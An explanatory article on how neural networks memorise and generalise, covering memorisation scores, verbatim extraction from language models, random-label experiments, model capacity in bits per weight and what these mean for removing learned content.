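# Memorisation and generalisation in neural networks, and how hard learned content is to remove

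## What do memorising and generalising mean?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or the start of a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. It learns how to do this from examples. It stores some of those examples more or less one by one, which is memorisation. From others it learns patterns that also give right answers on inputs absent from its training data, which is generalisation. Large networks do both, but not always at the same time. In what researchers call grokking, a network fits all its training examples early and starts to generalise only much later. The mixture matters when someone wants to remove something from a trained network, such as a person's address, the text of a copyrighted novel or instructions for making a weapon. Whether memorised content is harder to remove than general knowledge depends partly on what "memorised"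 and "general" mean.

### Training in brief

The adjustable parts of a network are its weights, numbers that set how strongly each internal unit acts on the next. Large language models have billions of them. Training starts from random weights and relies on a loss, a single number that grows as the network's outputs stray from the answers in the training data. Gradient descent brings the loss down. For each weight, the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a small distance in the direction that lowers it, and it repeats this many thousands of times. Many training runs add weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so that a weight stays large only if it keeps earning its size by lowering the loss. For one weight $w$, a step of both together is

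$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} - \eta\lambda w,$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\eta$ is the size of the step and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay.

Developers usually hold some examples back from training. Training accuracy is the share of the training examples that the network gets right, and test accuracy is the same share for the held-back examples. Training accuracy is often much higher. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) reports that image and text classifiers typically reach 95 to 100% on their training data even where test accuracy is only 50 to 80%. So these classifiers get some training examples right because they trained on those very examples, but the gap between the two accuracies doesn't show which ones.

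### The memorisation score

Feldman supplied a definition that works example by example. Train many models on the full training set, train many more on the same set with one example left out, and compare how often each group gets that example right. For a training procedure $A$, a training set $D$ and an example $i$ with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, the memorisation score is

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,D,i)=\Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i]\;-\;\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus\{x_i\})}[f(x_i)=y_i].$$

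Here $f$ is a trained model, and $D\setminus\{x_i\}$ is the training set without the example $x_i$. The formula uses probabilities because training involves randomness, such as in the starting weights, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models.

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a photo of a cat labelled "chair". Suppose that 98% of the models trained with this photo call it a chair, which counts as right because it matches the label, and 2% of those trained without it do. Its score is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. Nothing else in the data suggests that this animal is a chair, so a model can give that answer only by storing it. Perhaps 99% of models label an ordinary cat photo "cat" whether or not it was in their training set, because the other cat photos are enough to learn from, so its score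 is near 0. A network trained on both photos would give each its training label, so its training accuracy would not show which label it had memorised.

Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when its score passes some fixed level, such as 0.5. He also points out that the average score over a training set equals, in expectation, the gap between training and test accuracy. The first term of the formula, averaged over all examples, is the training accuracy. The second is accuracy on an example the model has not seen, which is what test accuracy measures. A classifier with 100% training accuracy and 75% test accuracy therefore has an average score of about 0.25.

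Computing the score exactly is impractical for most datasets because each example needs its own set of retrained models. With 50,000 images, even a reasonably precise estimate would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) reduced this number by training each model on a random 70% of the data, so that each image was in the training data for some models but not others. They then compared the two groups of models for each image. This took 2,000 models for ImageNet, a large photo collection, and 4,000 for each of two smaller datasets. As expected, images with scores near 0 were clearly typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled.

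### Cross-influence

The score measures the effect of an example on itself. Put a second example $j$ inside the brackets and the same formula gives the effect of one example on the prediction for another, which Triantafillou and colleagues call cross-influence:

$$\mathrm{xinf}(A,D,i,j)=\Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_j)=y_j]\;-\;\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus\{x_i\})}[f(x_j)=y_j].$$

Feldman and Zhang applied this formula to test images. A test image is never in the training data, so if training raises accuracy on it, the improvement must come from training on other images, and this effect is generalisation.

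When content is common in the training data, no single example has much effect on how the network handles new cases. A network will recognise a cat in a new photo with or without any particular cat photo from its training data, so each training photo's cross-influence on the new one is close to zero. If all the cat photos were removed, the network would have no basis for the label. A measurement that drops one example at a time will miss this combined influence.

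A high memorisation score is also compatible with generalisation. In ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in which a training image with a score of at least 0.25 raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by 15 percentage points or more. The pairs included 1,462 different test images, and for 1,298 of these, only one training image had an effect that large. The two images in most pairs looked alike. A network can memorise an unusual photo and still use it to classify a new photo that is unusual in the same way.

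### Word-for-word reproduction

Language models need another measure as well, because much of the concern about them is over text that they repeat. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it, and generates text by repeating this step. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gave what has become the standard test of verbatim memorisation. Researchers prompt the model with the opening of a training passage, have it pick the most likely token at each step, and check whether it continues the passage word for word. If the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", and the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the passage counts as memorised. The usual minimum is a match of 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, according to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about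 memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026).

This test needs only one model, while the memorisation score needs hundreds or thousands. The two can give different results. Their names are also easy to confuse, because *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) uses "memorization score" for the share of a passage's tokens that a model reproduces, which is a different quantity from Feldman's.

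A larger difficulty is that a model can produce a string without having memorised it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that a model asked to add two numbers may give the right answer even if its training data never contained that sum. Even if the data did include the question "What is 2^100?" with its 31-digit answer, the model could still get the answer by arithmetic. They therefore measure memorisation in bits, after excluding what a good general model could predict. More simply, a model can copy a string from its prompt. In Cooper's example, a prompt supplies the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and tells a chatbot to repeat it. The chatbot's correct reply is no evidence about its training.

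In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights and collected the 50-token sequences whose second half the models could complete from the first. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the data and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the sequences. The researchers traced some of these and found near-copies of each still in the data. When they deleted every stretch of text that shared at least five tokens in a row with one of the original sequences, the retrained models completed about 1% of them, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. In a second experiment, they trained existing models on copies of a recent text in which random tokens replaced up to half the original ones. Even a model with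 half a billion weights could then write out the intact text, which it had never seen whole.

Most of that 40% looks to me like a problem with the word "copy" rather than a triumph of generalisation.

The models had still stored those passages, but from near-copies that an exact search misses. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, and they reject the stronger conclusion that reproduction is unreliable evidence of memorisation. They argue that a claim of memorisation needs a baseline of comparable text that the model cannot have seen.

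They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, a model whose data are public, and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. With continuations of 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the passages it had trained on and about 1.84% of the unseen ones, so chance and predictability could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the second figure came from one passage that turned out not to be new. Carlini and colleagues had made a rougher comparison, using a sample weighted towards repeated text. GPT-Neo completed 40% of passages from its own training data, while the similarly sized GPT-2, trained on other data, completed about 6%, mostly number sequences and common phrases. A match is therefore good evidence of memorisation only when it is long. Even a genuine match may be of little interest,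 since the sequences that passed a 25-token test in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) included many software licences and other boilerplate.

A model's failure to output a text also proves little about whether the model memorised it. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, with a later book by the same author. For 68.5% of the older novel, the model gave the true wording a higher probability than it gave any unseen passage of the newer one. Yet only 12.3% of the novel would be likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. The rest of the memorised text was in the weights but would hardly ever appear in an output.

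### From passage to skill

Passages, facts and abilities differ in how many training items carry them and in how far they reach beyond those items.

| Content | Example | Effect of leaving out one training item | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim passage | A page of a novel | Large if the page occurs once, small if copies remain | That wording |
| Isolated fact | A private person's birthday | Large if one item states it | Rewordings of the fact |
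| Widely repeated fact | Paris is the capital of France | Almost none | Rewordings of the fact |
| Concept | What cats look like, or who Harry Potter is | Almost none | New questions and cases within the subject |
| Skill | Addition | Almost none | New inputs of the same kind |

Here, a fact is a specific association that nobody could work out from other knowledge. A concept is what a model has learned about a whole subject or category from many examples, and a skill is a procedure that it can apply to new inputs. A model can lose a passage but keep the related concept, even when both concern the same book. *Obliviate* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) describes a method designed to stop a model from reciting *Harry Potter* while leaving it able to answer questions about Harry Potter.

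"Paris is the capital of France" has features of both memorised and generalised content. Many documents state it, so leaving one out makes almost no difference, and each has a memorisation score near zero, as an ordinary cat photo does. By that measure the fact looks like general knowledge, and like the concept, it has many training items behind it. But a model could not deduce it from a rule, even if it had learned every other capital. Learning it also doesn't help the model with the capital of Peru, so it is as narrow as the birthday.

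*Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) shows that repetition can lower an item's memorisation score even when models reproduce the item more closely. Meeus and colleagues trained 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-weight language model, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer items. Most items were unique, but 100 of the answers came with four near-copies, each with one token changed. A version of the memorisation score that uses loss instead of right answers averaged 1.41 for the unique items and 0.50 for those with near-copies. Yet the models' answers matched the repeated items far more closely, with an average overlap of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.07 for the unique ones. When one version was missing from the training data, models could still learn the answer from its near-copies. A low score can therefore mean that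 a model learned a general rule, or only that it saw the same thing several times.

### Forget set, retain set and retrained reference

Researchers who study removal divide the training data into a forget set, whose effect they want to remove, and a retain set, which holds everything else. They compare the resulting model with a retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the content to be removed. The reference can still get items in the forget set right. If the set is one ordinary cat photo, for example, the reference will still classify it as a cat. What to leave out when training the reference depends on whether the aim is to undo the effect of the listed examples alone (untraining) or to remove everything learned about their subject (concept removal). For some skills, the reference may not exist even in principle. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection,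 which a model may learn from so many different images that there is no natural subset of the data to leave out.

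## Why do networks memorise, and which items do they memorise?

Researchers traditionally explained memorisation by model size. A model with more weights than training examples has room to store them all, and according to statistical theory it would then do badly on new cases. On that view, a network that generalises well must be too small to memorise its data, or something in its training must stop it from doing so.

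### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this view on image classifiers. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, and gave each of its 50,000 training photos a class picked at random. A photo of a frog might now carry the label "truck". Since the labels no longer had anything to do with the pictures, a network could get them all right only by memorising them. The network and its training settings stayed the same as for the true labels. The researchers then did the same with ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photos in 1,000 classes. These results come from runs without weight decay or other standard aids to generalisation:

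| Dataset and labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true labels | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet, true labels | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The CIFAR-10 network memorised all 50,000 random labels, and training took only modestly longer than with the true ones. Its test accuracy was necessarily no better than guessing. Networks could even fit images made of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, training accuracy stayed at 100% and test accuracy fell steadily as the random share grew. The networks were learning whatever real pattern remained and memorising the rest.

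Capacity, the most information about its training data that a network can store, is the same whichever labels the photos carry. Yet one set of labels led to a test accuracy of 86% and the other to 10%, so capacity alone cannot explain why the first network generalised. The same difficulty appears in the mathematics. One standard measure, Rademacher complexity, is how closely, on average, the best function $f$ in a class $F$ can match random labels $\sigma_i$, each +1 or −1, on $n$ inputs $x_i$:

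$$R(F)=\text{average over }\sigma\text{ of }\;\max_{f\in F}\;\frac{\sigma_1 f(x_1)+\cdots+\sigma_n f(x_n)}{n}.$$

When this number is small, theory guarantees that training and test accuracy will be close. For networks that can fit any labels, it is about 1, its maximum, and the theory gives no useful guarantee. Zhang and colleagues proved that even a two-layer network can fit any labelling of $n$ distinct examples if it has $2n+d$ weights, where $d$ is the number of values that describe each example. For CIFAR-10 at the image size they used, that is about 102,000 weights, and their main CIFAR-10 network had 1.6 million.

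Restraints on training help networks generalise, but networks also generalise without them, so the traditional view fails even when restraints are taken into account. With weight decay, dropout (switching off random units during training) and randomly altered copies of the photos, test accuracy on ImageNet was 77.84%. Without any of these it was still 59.80%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. A network trained with both weight decay and dropout also memorised 91% of the random ImageNet labels.

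The remaining explanations are the data and which of the many possible fits gradient descent reaches. In a linear model, gradient descent starting from zero reaches the exact fit with the smallest weight norm, a measure of the weights' overall size. But a small norm can't be the whole explanation. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one way of preprocessing the images raised the norm from about 220 to 390 and halved the test error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly concludes from the random-label result that a useful theory of generalisation has to include something besides the architecture, such as norms or the geometry of the data.

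### Simple patterns come first

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that a network able to store all its training data still learns shared patterns first. They randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tracked accuracy through training. Accuracy on held-back images peaked before the network had fitted its training data, then dropped as the network fitted the random labels.

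In another experiment, they trained a network for a single pass through the data, from 100 different random starts. With real images, the network got many of the same examples right every time and many others wrong every time. When random noise replaced the images, how often the network got each example right varied about as much as chance would produce. Real data therefore contain easy examples, which fit patterns that many others share. A likely reason networks learn shared patterns before random labels is that learning a shared pattern lowers the loss on thousands of examples at once, while learning a random label lowers it on only one.

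A network can learn patterns while it memorises, even when every label is random. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training on randomly labelled photos could help a network when it later trained on new photos, but did harm under some conditions.

Arpit and colleagues also found that dropout could hinder the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data. Feldman disputes the interpretation that memorisation is therefore a dispensable by-product of training. With the true labels, nearly all of Arpit and colleagues' networks still reached almost perfect training accuracy, while test accuracy was at most 78%, so they must have memorised many labels. Only two techniques kept training accuracy down, to about 97%, and they were also the ones for which a weaker ability to fit noise clearly went with worse test accuracy.

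### The long-tail argument

Feldman argues that networks memorise because doing so improves their accuracy on new cases. A class such as "bird" is a mixture of many smaller groups, which differ in species, viewing angle and whether the bird appears in close-up or against the sky. A few groups are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. Suppose a learner cannot label a group reliably until it has trained on a member of it. In a training set of $n$ examples, some groups will have exactly one member, and the question is whether the learner should memorise that member's label.

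If the group makes up about one in $n$ of all cases, where $n$ is the number of training examples, it will probably turn up again, and memorising the label will help. If the group is far rarer, or the example is an outlier, memorising the label helps very little. With only one example, the learner cannot tell which of these is true. Groups with a frequency near $1/n$ are individually rare, but a long tail contains so many of them that ignoring them all would cause many errors. The learner therefore has to memorise some examples that won't help in order to capture the ones that will.

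Feldman turned this into a theorem. In the simplest case, for examples that appear once, it states that

$$\text{expected error}\;\ge\;\text{lowest possible error}+\tau_1 m,\qquad \tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}.$$

Here $m$ is the expected number of once-seen examples that the trained model gets wrong, and $\alpha$ is the unknown frequency of a group. The chance that a group of frequency $\alpha$ appears exactly once is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so $\tau_1$ is the frequency that a learner should expect of a group it has seen once. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, in which the $k$-th most common group is $1/k$ as frequent as the most common one. Then $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, roughly five times the frequency of the rarest group. About 17% of the examples appear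 once. In a ten-class problem, a learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate of about 15%.

The same argument applies to wrong labels. If a group has only one example, and its label is more likely to be right than any other label would be, the best policy is to memorise it, even though this sometimes means memorising a mistake. The benefit of memorising shrinks as labels become less reliable.

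The argument assumes that the learner cannot work out a rare group's label from the other groups, and that memorising one member of a group helps it label the rest. If few groups have frequencies near $1/n$, for instance because every group has plenty of examples, failing to fit the groups seen only once barely raises the error on new data. For a mislabelled photo in a well-represented group, the correct label can be learned from the other members, and memorising the wrong one can do harm. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, adds that memorising can lower performance when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to more typical datasets.

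Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem explains only why memorising helps, not how gradient descent leads to it. Feldman and Zhang suggest that developers unintentionally cause memorisation by choosing the training settings that give the best test accuracy.

### What happens without the memorised images

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory by removing images with high memorisation scores and retraining. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points when the same number of images were removed at random. By this measure, the memorised images contributed only slightly more to accuracy than average.

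In CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, they found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image strongly raised accuracy on one test image. When they retrained the network without the training images in these pairs, overall test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Each memorised image helped with one or a few similar images and hardly anything else, as the theory predicts.

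Some of this benefit is an artefact of how people collect photos. In the pairs with the strongest effects, the two images were nearly always near-duplicates or came from the same set of photos. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker effects, and most of those showed similar but separate scenes. MNIST yielded only 35 pairs. It has many examples of each digit and little variety among them, so a long-tail theory predicts few such pairs.

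Differential privacy tests the effect of preventing memorisation more directly than deleting images does, because the images stay in the training set. It guarantees mathematically that no single training example can change the model much, which stops a network from memorising individual labels. Feldman cites experiments in which models trained with this guarantee reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on a collection of house-number photos, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same kind of model without it. The noise that private training adds may also reduce accuracy in other ways, but the examples that private models get wrong are mostly outliers or atypical cases, which fits the theory. Preventing memorisation should therefore reduce accuracy most for groups with few examples.

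*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare items also helps a model beyond those items' own group, on new combinations of features.

### Repetition, size and prompt length

The passages that language models reproduce word for word tend to occur many times in the training data, whereas the images with high memorisation scores are rare ones. Much of this apparent conflict comes from the measures used, because extra copies of an item lower its memorisation score but make verbatim reproduction more likely.

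Carlini and colleagues gave the first detailed measurements of memorisation in 2022, using GPT-Neo models with between 125 million and 6 billion weights. In a sample weighted towards repeated text, each tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages reproduced by 19 percentage points. GPT-2 models of similar sizes, trained on other data, showed no such increase, so larger models' better general prediction does not explain it. The share also rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of times a passage appeared in the training data. The largest model completed 33% of passages when prompted with 50 tokens and 65% when prompted with 450. Unlike model size and repetition, prompt length affects only how much of the memorised text a test detects.

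Larger models also memorised more in other model families, but the amounts varied widely between families. An OPT model with 66 billion weights memorised a smaller share of GPT-Neo's training data than the smallest GPT-Neo did. OPT's training data overlapped with GPT-Neo's but had fewer duplicates. T5 models completed passages with 138 to 158 copies more easily than passages with 159 to 196, because most passages in the first group were largely blank space. Frequently copied text can differ from rarely copied text in other ways, so counting copies in an existing dataset cannot isolate the effect of repetition.

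### Controlled insertions

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, dealt with this problem by randomising how often each inserted text appeared. They trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. Each model had a twin that trained on the same text plus book passages, biographies, benchmark questions and other items. Each item was randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and the researchers removed matching documents from the rest of the data. Any systematic difference between items assigned different numbers of copies must then come from the number of copies.

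Memorisation rose with repetition, and the larger model needed fewer copies. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger body of text, so memorisation depends on an item's frequency relative to everything else. When items appeared only in the first quarter of training, the 1-billion-weight model held them for a time, but training on other text had displaced them by the end. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorised more than when they were spread throughout.

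The number of copies at which memorisation appeared varied with how it was measured and with model size. For Wikipedia passages, repetition had a clear effect on an 8-billion-weight model's loss at 4 copies, but on exact reproduction only at 16. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports a separate controlled experiment with books, in which a 1-billion-weight model needed about 64 exposures for substantial word-for-word recall and larger models needed fewer.

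Models could memorise the answer to a benchmark question from a single copy, which was enough to raise accuracy on three of the benchmarks. With few exceptions, this did not help them with other questions from the same benchmark. For a biography with 16 copies, attempts to recover a personal detail from an 8-billion-weight model were close to 100% accurate when the prompt supplied most of the other details, but much less accurate when it gave only the name. The model also memorised some kinds of detail within a biography, such as occupations and email addresses, differently from others, so it could store one fact from a document without storing another.

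### Whole books

An average over a large dataset can hide a text that a model has memorised in full. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) therefore measured memorisation book by book, for 200 books and 14 models with public weights. Half the books were a random sample from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. They chose the other half to include both famous and obscure works. At closely spaced points in each book, they calculated the probability that a model would reproduce the next 50 tokens exactly.

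The table shows what share of each of two novels lies in passages above a given probability. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta, the developer of the Llama models, over its use of books.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at least 1% | The same book, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% |
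| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% |

Llama 3.1 70B could write out an entire *Harry Potter* novel almost word for word, and it had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. Yet only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3 passed the threshold for memorisation, which was a 0.1% probability that the model would reproduce the passage. Most of the 200 books had less than 2% of their text above that threshold. These results are for models that simply continue a text, so they don't measure how much commercial chatbots reproduce.

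Chance does not explain the high figures. In a novel published after the Llama models' training ended, only the copyright notice and popular quotations exceeded the threshold. Model size alone does not explain the high figures either, because Llama 1 65B is almost as large as Llama 3.1 70B but memorised far less of *Harry Potter*. Something else about the training must have mattered, and the number of exposures is an obvious candidate given the *Hubble* results.

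Networks probably memorise famous texts better because those texts are copied more often. Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular books into training data equally often, expecting models to memorise the popular ones better because people discuss them more online. The 1-billion-weight model memorised both about equally, and the 8-billion-weight model memorised the popular books only slightly better. Outside such experiments, well-known texts have many more copies. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, searched one training corpus for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up". Exact matches of 25 words covered 56.4% of the song, and matches of five words covered 94.2%. The matches came from at least 147 documents, and the researchers also found the lyrics on the wider web in program code, a news report and a restaurant review.

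Jha and colleagues examined songs, poems and books, and found that the passages models could reproduce were often those with the most matching documents, such as choruses and famous quotations. They do not treat this as proof that a model learned the words from any particular document. It does mean that the official copy of a work may be only a small part of what a model learned it from.

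## How much can a network memorise, and what happens when it is full?

A model with 70 billion weights can memorise a whole novel, but no model has the capacity to memorise every passage of a training set of hundreds of billions of tokens.

### Memorisation in bits

Morris and colleagues divide the information a trained model holds about its data into two parts. Unintended memorisation is information about the particular dataset, and generalisation is information about the process that produced the data, such as English grammar or the rules of addition. Both can be measured in bits, because a model that predicts text can also compress it. If a model gives a string $x$ the probability $p(x)$, arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can encode the string in about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits. Better predictions therefore give shorter codes. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit,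 while a token with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten.

The next step is to subtract what general knowledge would achieve alone. A second model, used for comparison, stands in for that knowledge, and the memorised part is whatever the trained model saves beyond it:

$$\text{unintended memorisation of }x=\max\left(0,\;\log_2\frac{p_{\text{trained}}(x)}{p_{\text{comparison}}(x)}\right).$$

If the comparison model needs 40 bits to encode somebody's address and the trained model needs 5, the trained model has memorised 35 bits of the address. If both models need 5 bits to encode the answer to a sum, the trained model's good prediction counts as generalisation and its unintended memorisation is zero.

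With ordinary text, any general knowledge that the comparison model lacks will look like memorisation. Morris and colleagues avoided this by training models on random strings, with each token drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. One string gives no information about another, so the best general predictor gives each token a probability of 1/2,048 and needs 11 bits to encode it. A model can get below 11 bits per token only by storing the strings.

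They trained GPT-style models with about 100,000 to 20 million weights from scratch on sets of these strings, each 64 tokens long. As the sets grew, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off, and that level is the model's capacity. Capacity was about 3.6 bits per weight, with 3.51 for weights stored in 16 bits and 3.83 for weights stored in 32. Doubling the precision raised capacity by only 9%, so training uses little of the extra precision for storage.

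One string carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model with a million weights therefore has room for about

$$\frac{3.6\times 1{,}000{,}000}{704}\approx 5{,}100$$

strings. If it trains on 10,000 strings, it can hold on average about half the information in each.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for large models, if the figure holds for models hundreds of times larger than those in the experiment. A model with 8 billion weights would hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Spread over 500 billion training tokens, that is about 0.06 bits per token, so the model could memorise only a small fraction of its data. But a novel of 100,000 tokens needs at most 1.1 million bits at 11 bits per token, less than a twenty-thousandth of the total, so the model would still have plenty of room for a few hundred books that appear many times in the data.

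### Why estimates of capacity differ

The facts that people want a model to know are very different from random strings. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people and counted only the bits needed to specify the facts, regardless of how they were worded. For example, there were 67,200 possible birth dates, so specifying one takes about 16 bits. Birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun bring the total to about 48 bits per person, and specifying the person's name adds roughly 12 more in a set of some 30,000 people. The city where a person works adds nothing to the total because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters, a rule that a model can learn once and apply to everyone.

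Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, a million weights could store the facts about roughly 33,000 such people. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to 1 bit per weight. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight. Capacity for useful facts also fell by a factor of 20 when seven-eighths of the training tokens were "junk" and each useful fact appeared 100 times. Putting a special token in front of the useful text, as a web address might mark a Wikipedia page, reduced the drop to a factor of two.

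In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the random-string measurement on adapters, small sets of new weights that developers add to a model and train while its original weights stay fixed. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured small networks that had to memorise one random label for each input.

| Work | What the model stored | Bits per weight |
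|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings, training from scratch | 3.51 (16-bit) or 3.83 (32-bit) |
| Tan and colleagues | Random strings, training all weights of a small pretrained model | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random strings, training adapters on the same model | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts, 1,000 exposures each | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts, 100 exposures each | 1 |
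| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |

Length of training explains some of the spread. When Tan and colleagues trained all the weights of their small model, they measured 3.04 bits per weight after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. Where the weights are in the model also matters. An adapter with about 37,000 weights stored 3.06 bits per weight when attached to the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. Another of about the same size stored 2.03 when attached to the attention layers, which carry information between tokens.

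The kind of content also matters, though its effect is harder to isolate. A model memorising a random string has to reproduce one fixed sequence, and every bit saved on any token counts towards the total. The wording of the biographies varied between exposures, so models had to learn the sentence patterns as well as the facts, but only the facts counted. The experiments also differed in training length and precision, so no single cause has been established for the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per weight. Song and Ye's much lower figure may come from a task in which each input offers only one label to store, or from their training settings. A figure in bits per weight therefore depends on the data and training as well as the network, and is best read as a lower bound on what the network could hold.

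Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, reject the idea that networks store a fixed number of bits per weight. They trained one-layer transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France". They showed each fact up to 40,000 times and carefully tuned the training settings. They then looked for the smallest width, the number of values with which the network represents each token, that allowed perfect recall. From 45 to 49,920 facts, the necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They attribute the less favourable, linear relationship in earlier work to short training and limited tuning.

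Their result, however, excludes one part of the network, the table that holds a list of values for every person, place or relation. They report this table separately, and it grew with the dataset. The information in random facts must be somewhere in the weights, and a 16-bit weight cannot hold more than 16 bits. So if the rest of the network grows slowly, the table must hold a growing share of the information. Their experiments suggest that earlier studies underestimated capacity, but the number of bits in the weights still limits it.

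### How much of its capacity does a model use?

Ordinary training can use very little of a network's capacity. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million weights, which could probably store several million bits, on 2,000 addition problems. Training on worked answers stored about 193 bits specific to those problems. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for generating right answers, stored about 57 bits and reached the same accuracy. They also planted secret eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits, among other training examples. Over three passes through the data, training on worked answers stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times. A model can thus store part of a fact, which a test for exact recall would miss. Reinforcement learning stored none of the secrets, because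 the model almost never generated them and so was almost never rewarded for them.

For large commercial models, the evidence on capacity is indirect. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 models with public weights, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. The logarithm of a model's size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy. Newer models did not recall detectably more than older ones of the same size, although scores on reasoning benchmarks have risen quickly at any given size. Li concludes that better methods let developers fit skills, but not rare facts, into fewer weights. That fits the biographies, where a rule saved space and an arbitrary birth date could not. But Li takes a figure of 2 to 4 bits per weight from earlier work instead of measuring it. Larger models also usually train on more text, so size may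 not be the only cause of better recall.

### Double descent

As a model gains parameters (in a network, its weights), its test error can fall, rise and then fall again, which researchers call double descent. The traditional view that oversized models do badly on new cases implies a U-shaped curve, with only the first fall and the rise. Experiments with very large models showed the second fall. *Memorizing without overfitting* (2020) reproduces double descent in simulations with 512 training points. Test error rises sharply as the number of parameters approaches 512, where the model can only just fit every point, and falls again beyond that.

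The usual explanation is that at the peak, essentially only one function fits all the points, noise included, and a slight change in the data changes that fit drastically. With more parameters, many exact fits exist, and *The generalization error of random features regression* (2019) reports a conjecture that gradient descent selects the simplest of them.

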